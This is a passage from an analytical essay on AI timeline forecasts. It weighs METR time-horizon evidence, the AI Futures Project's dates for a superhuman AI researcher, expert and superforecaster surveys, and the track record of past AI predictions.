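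OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computation, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3. However, OpenAI asked about the newest AI compared with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the total uplift over having no AI must be larger. Given these answers, a total uplift of 7 still looks high, unless GPT-5.2 was already providing most of it.

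The forecast for TED-AI has a separate weakness, because METR's measurements of the pace of AI research provide little evidence about whether an excellent AI researcher would soon outperform the best lawyers, surgeons and chemists. Tadepalli points out that people who forecast later dates usually doubt this step, because AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. The AI Futures Project concedes that its model's conversion from research ability to general ability is "very rough". The range of 35% to 65% relies on this conversion, which the new evidence informs less than any other part of the model.

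The evidence is also weaker for an explosion than for automation. It made Davidson much more confident that more capable AI supplies more research labour, but only slightly more confident that this labour could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips, because computing power could still run short later.

Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work suggests that these extrapolations start from horizons that are too long. The original *AI 2027* scenario had an 80% horizon 111 times as long as Naam's estimate for OpenAI's internal tasks. For September 2026, the horizon inferred from the capabilities index was 26.7 hours, while Naam's figure for OpenAI's real work was about 12 minutes. That gap is seven doublings, so even if both horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach a given horizon in real work more than two years later than the benchmarks suggest.

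The comparison is imperfect because some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI. But it shows a real gap in methods that begin with benchmark scores. The November forecasts partly avoid this problem because they start from the speed of research, but METR inferred that speed mainly from benchmark results.

Mowshowitz accepts most of the group's reasoning but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He also asks why it took METR to change so many minds, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months.

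The gap between Mowshowitz's forecast and the AI Futures Project's is small compared with how much the group revised its own dates over the year. Mowshowitz argues that when progress is accelerating, a small change in the estimated rate can move the date a lot, which is a reason to expect more revisions. The filtered model's median of February 2027 will be among the first of these dates that can be tested.

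## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

The forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 come from a handful of people. In surveys of hundreds or thousands of people, the median date is usually decades later.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and to members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026, including dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

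- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist. The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming that it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

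The 2050 estimate therefore excludes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it changes the experts' figures to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This adjustment is approximate because each figure is a median and may come from a different person.

### Why 2050 does not contradict 2027

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) only has to be good at one kind of work, and its owner can keep it secret, whereas the panel's AGI has to be good at every desk job, affordable, on sale, and impressive enough to convince most of the panel. An AI company could therefore automate its research in 2027 and still take years to sell anything that meets the panel's definition.

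Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release.

The forecasts are also based on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, while the panel's median year is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel also answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

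Allowing a few years for prices to fall and panellists to agree would not fully reconcile the two forecasts. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, while the panel's median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons suggest one source of the disagreement. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, but the two together imply that the next doubling or so would take more than two years. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or their answers differed because one question asked how long the horizon would be and the other asked in what year it would reach a given length. On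 May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

The wording of a question can move a forecast much further than that. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

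Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found the gap between the task and occupation forecasts surprising and could not fully explain it. Respondents who were asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them not to.

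A smaller change in wording also mattered. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. For the task question, the first method produced a 50% chance in 17 years (2040) and the second in 34 years (2057). Grace and colleagues weighted the two methods equally, so the 2047 estimate is partly a compromise between them.

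The statistical method also affects the date. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, which need not be the typical respondent's own date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports its panel's median answer, so it means little that the panel's date of 2050 is close to 2047.

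Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Low response rates are a common weakness of large surveys, and the team took sensible precautions. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, offered a $50 reward, and checked for signs of biased participation, but found none that would change the results much. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

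### What researchers said about an intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues also described the argument for an explosion to some respondents: if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct.

The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. These estimates had hardly changed since 2016, although the predicted date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 alone.

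These questions fit the staged forecasts badly because they cover only the period after the explosion that is supposed to produce machines that can do everything. Someone who expected that explosion might give a low chance of a further one. The questions also ask about technology in general, which could lag well behind AI.

AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers in a 2024 wave of its survey. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

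### Polls, revised dates and appeals

*The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports Anthropic's August 2026 poll of its own staff and a sample of US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. This is a different milestone from self-reprogramming AI, because a system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run an AI laboratory.

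The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'*. That is a large revision for one year, though "superhuman AI" is a looser milestone than a SAR or the panel's AGI.

Public warnings are easy to mistake for forecasts of this kind. In September 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper on the intelligence explosion with OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and others. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they describe a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks, and estimate that a developer whose AI had expert-level research skills could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They call an explosion far from certain and list things that could prevent it, including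 limited computing power and slow training runs.

The white paper's signatories ask governments to monitor the automation of AI research and to prepare ways of pausing it. Olson's report gives no date for an intelligence explosion, and someone who expected one in 2045 could sign such a paper as readily as someone who expected one in 2027. The signatories' standing is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence for one date over the other.

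*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This preference doesn't show that they think superintelligence is close, since they might hold it because of harms that AI is already causing.

### Predictions that came too early

Most of the famous early predictions about AI were too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects many of them. In 1965 Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

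We can't learn from a list of failures how often people were right. The list is also biased, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that set its date too early can be proved wrong. Someone who said in 1965 that it would take until 2300 may have been much further off than Simon, but nobody can show that yet.

Vinge's prediction is still open. In his 1993 essay, he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005. The AI Futures Project's dates fall inside Vinge's window, but the panel's median falls well outside it. Even if the window turns out to be right, that would not tell us much about his understanding of self-improvement, because the window was 25 years wide and he based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

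In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts' predictions contradicted one another, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish them from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

By this standard the recent surveys look suspicious. The task forecast in 2023 and the panel's median in 2026 were both 24 years ahead. But the dates have not simply moved later as time passed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from more than a decade ago in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The panel's median lies at the end of that range.

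### Predictions that came too late

More recent forecasts of particular abilities have instead mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared the results of a 2022 tournament with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored later forecasts, including his own as a panel member.

| Event or measure | Forecast | Outcome |
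|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
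| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panellists) | Spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

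AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public claims about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. Its misses include a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so that prediction looks early rather than foolish, at least at that company. The ledger's results are compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

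Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do and what people would pay for it, but Todd also notes that they correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### From benchmarks to an unseen stage

This evidence helps a little in judging forecasts of automated research or superintelligence. Forecasters who expected slow progress on mathematics or time horizons should reconsider any later date that depended on that expectation.

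How far they should move is much less clear. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster expected AI to reach an 8-hour time horizon in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050, but AI reaches that horizon in 2027. That result is consistent with three different AGI dates. If the forecaster was wrong only about that benchmark, the AGI forecast stays at 2050. If everything will come three years sooner than expected, it moves to 2047. If everything is happening four times as fast as expected, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to six, and the forecast moves to 2032.

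The misses in the table are also not independent. Todd traces many of his own to two mistakes. He forecast about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both, and his later forecasts were more accurate. But this improvement shows skill at extending a measured trend, and nobody has yet been able to check guesses about where on the trend a SAR lies.

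Surprises like the olympiad result are a slightly better test, because they involve abilities AI had never shown before. Such abilities can arrive decades before most researchers expect them or, as with Simon's and Minsky's predictions, decades after the forecast date. I see no fixed correction to apply to forecasts of 2027 or 2050.

### Why informed people disagree

In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This is partly because people who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. The sample also has a selection problem, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, and ten came through personal referrals or an AI safety training programme's network.

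Researchers at AI companies may also know more than outsiders. One described watching years of confident objections turn out to be wrong, and Anthropic's staff use models that outsiders have not seen. However, Anthropic's staff and the US public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so private knowledge of current abilities does not obviously explain their very different expectations for 2030. Private knowledge of how fast research is progressing might explain the difference.

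Insiders have both knowledge and incentives, which makes the two harder to separate. Sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and gain from exaggeration. Academics face pressure in the other direction. One interviewee said that discussing the possibility of an intelligence explosion at a university could cost a researcher funding, and another said that it risked ridicule. Insiders may also understate their views in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press.

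People who have left the companies could help to distinguish these explanations, since they have worked there but are no longer paid by them. The four in the study had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to settle the question. Todd's scores are more informative, because superforecasters had the least to gain from hype and still underestimated progress more than the experts did. Having no financial stake did not make them accurate.

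Many forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates soon after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz records that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. If the report is good evidence, forecasters should revise their predictions in the same direction, but it would be a mistake to count those revisions as further evidence.

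Suppose five forecasters each give automated research in 2027 a 25% chance. METR then publishes a report whose findings are three times as likely if automated research will arrive that year as if it won't. Each forecaster should move to 50%. A reader who also starts at 25%, but treats the five revisions as five independent findings of the same strength, would end up at 99%, even though all five revisions were based on the same report.

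Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance what they think a result would mean, before they know how others will react to it. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in a pilot survey, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions.
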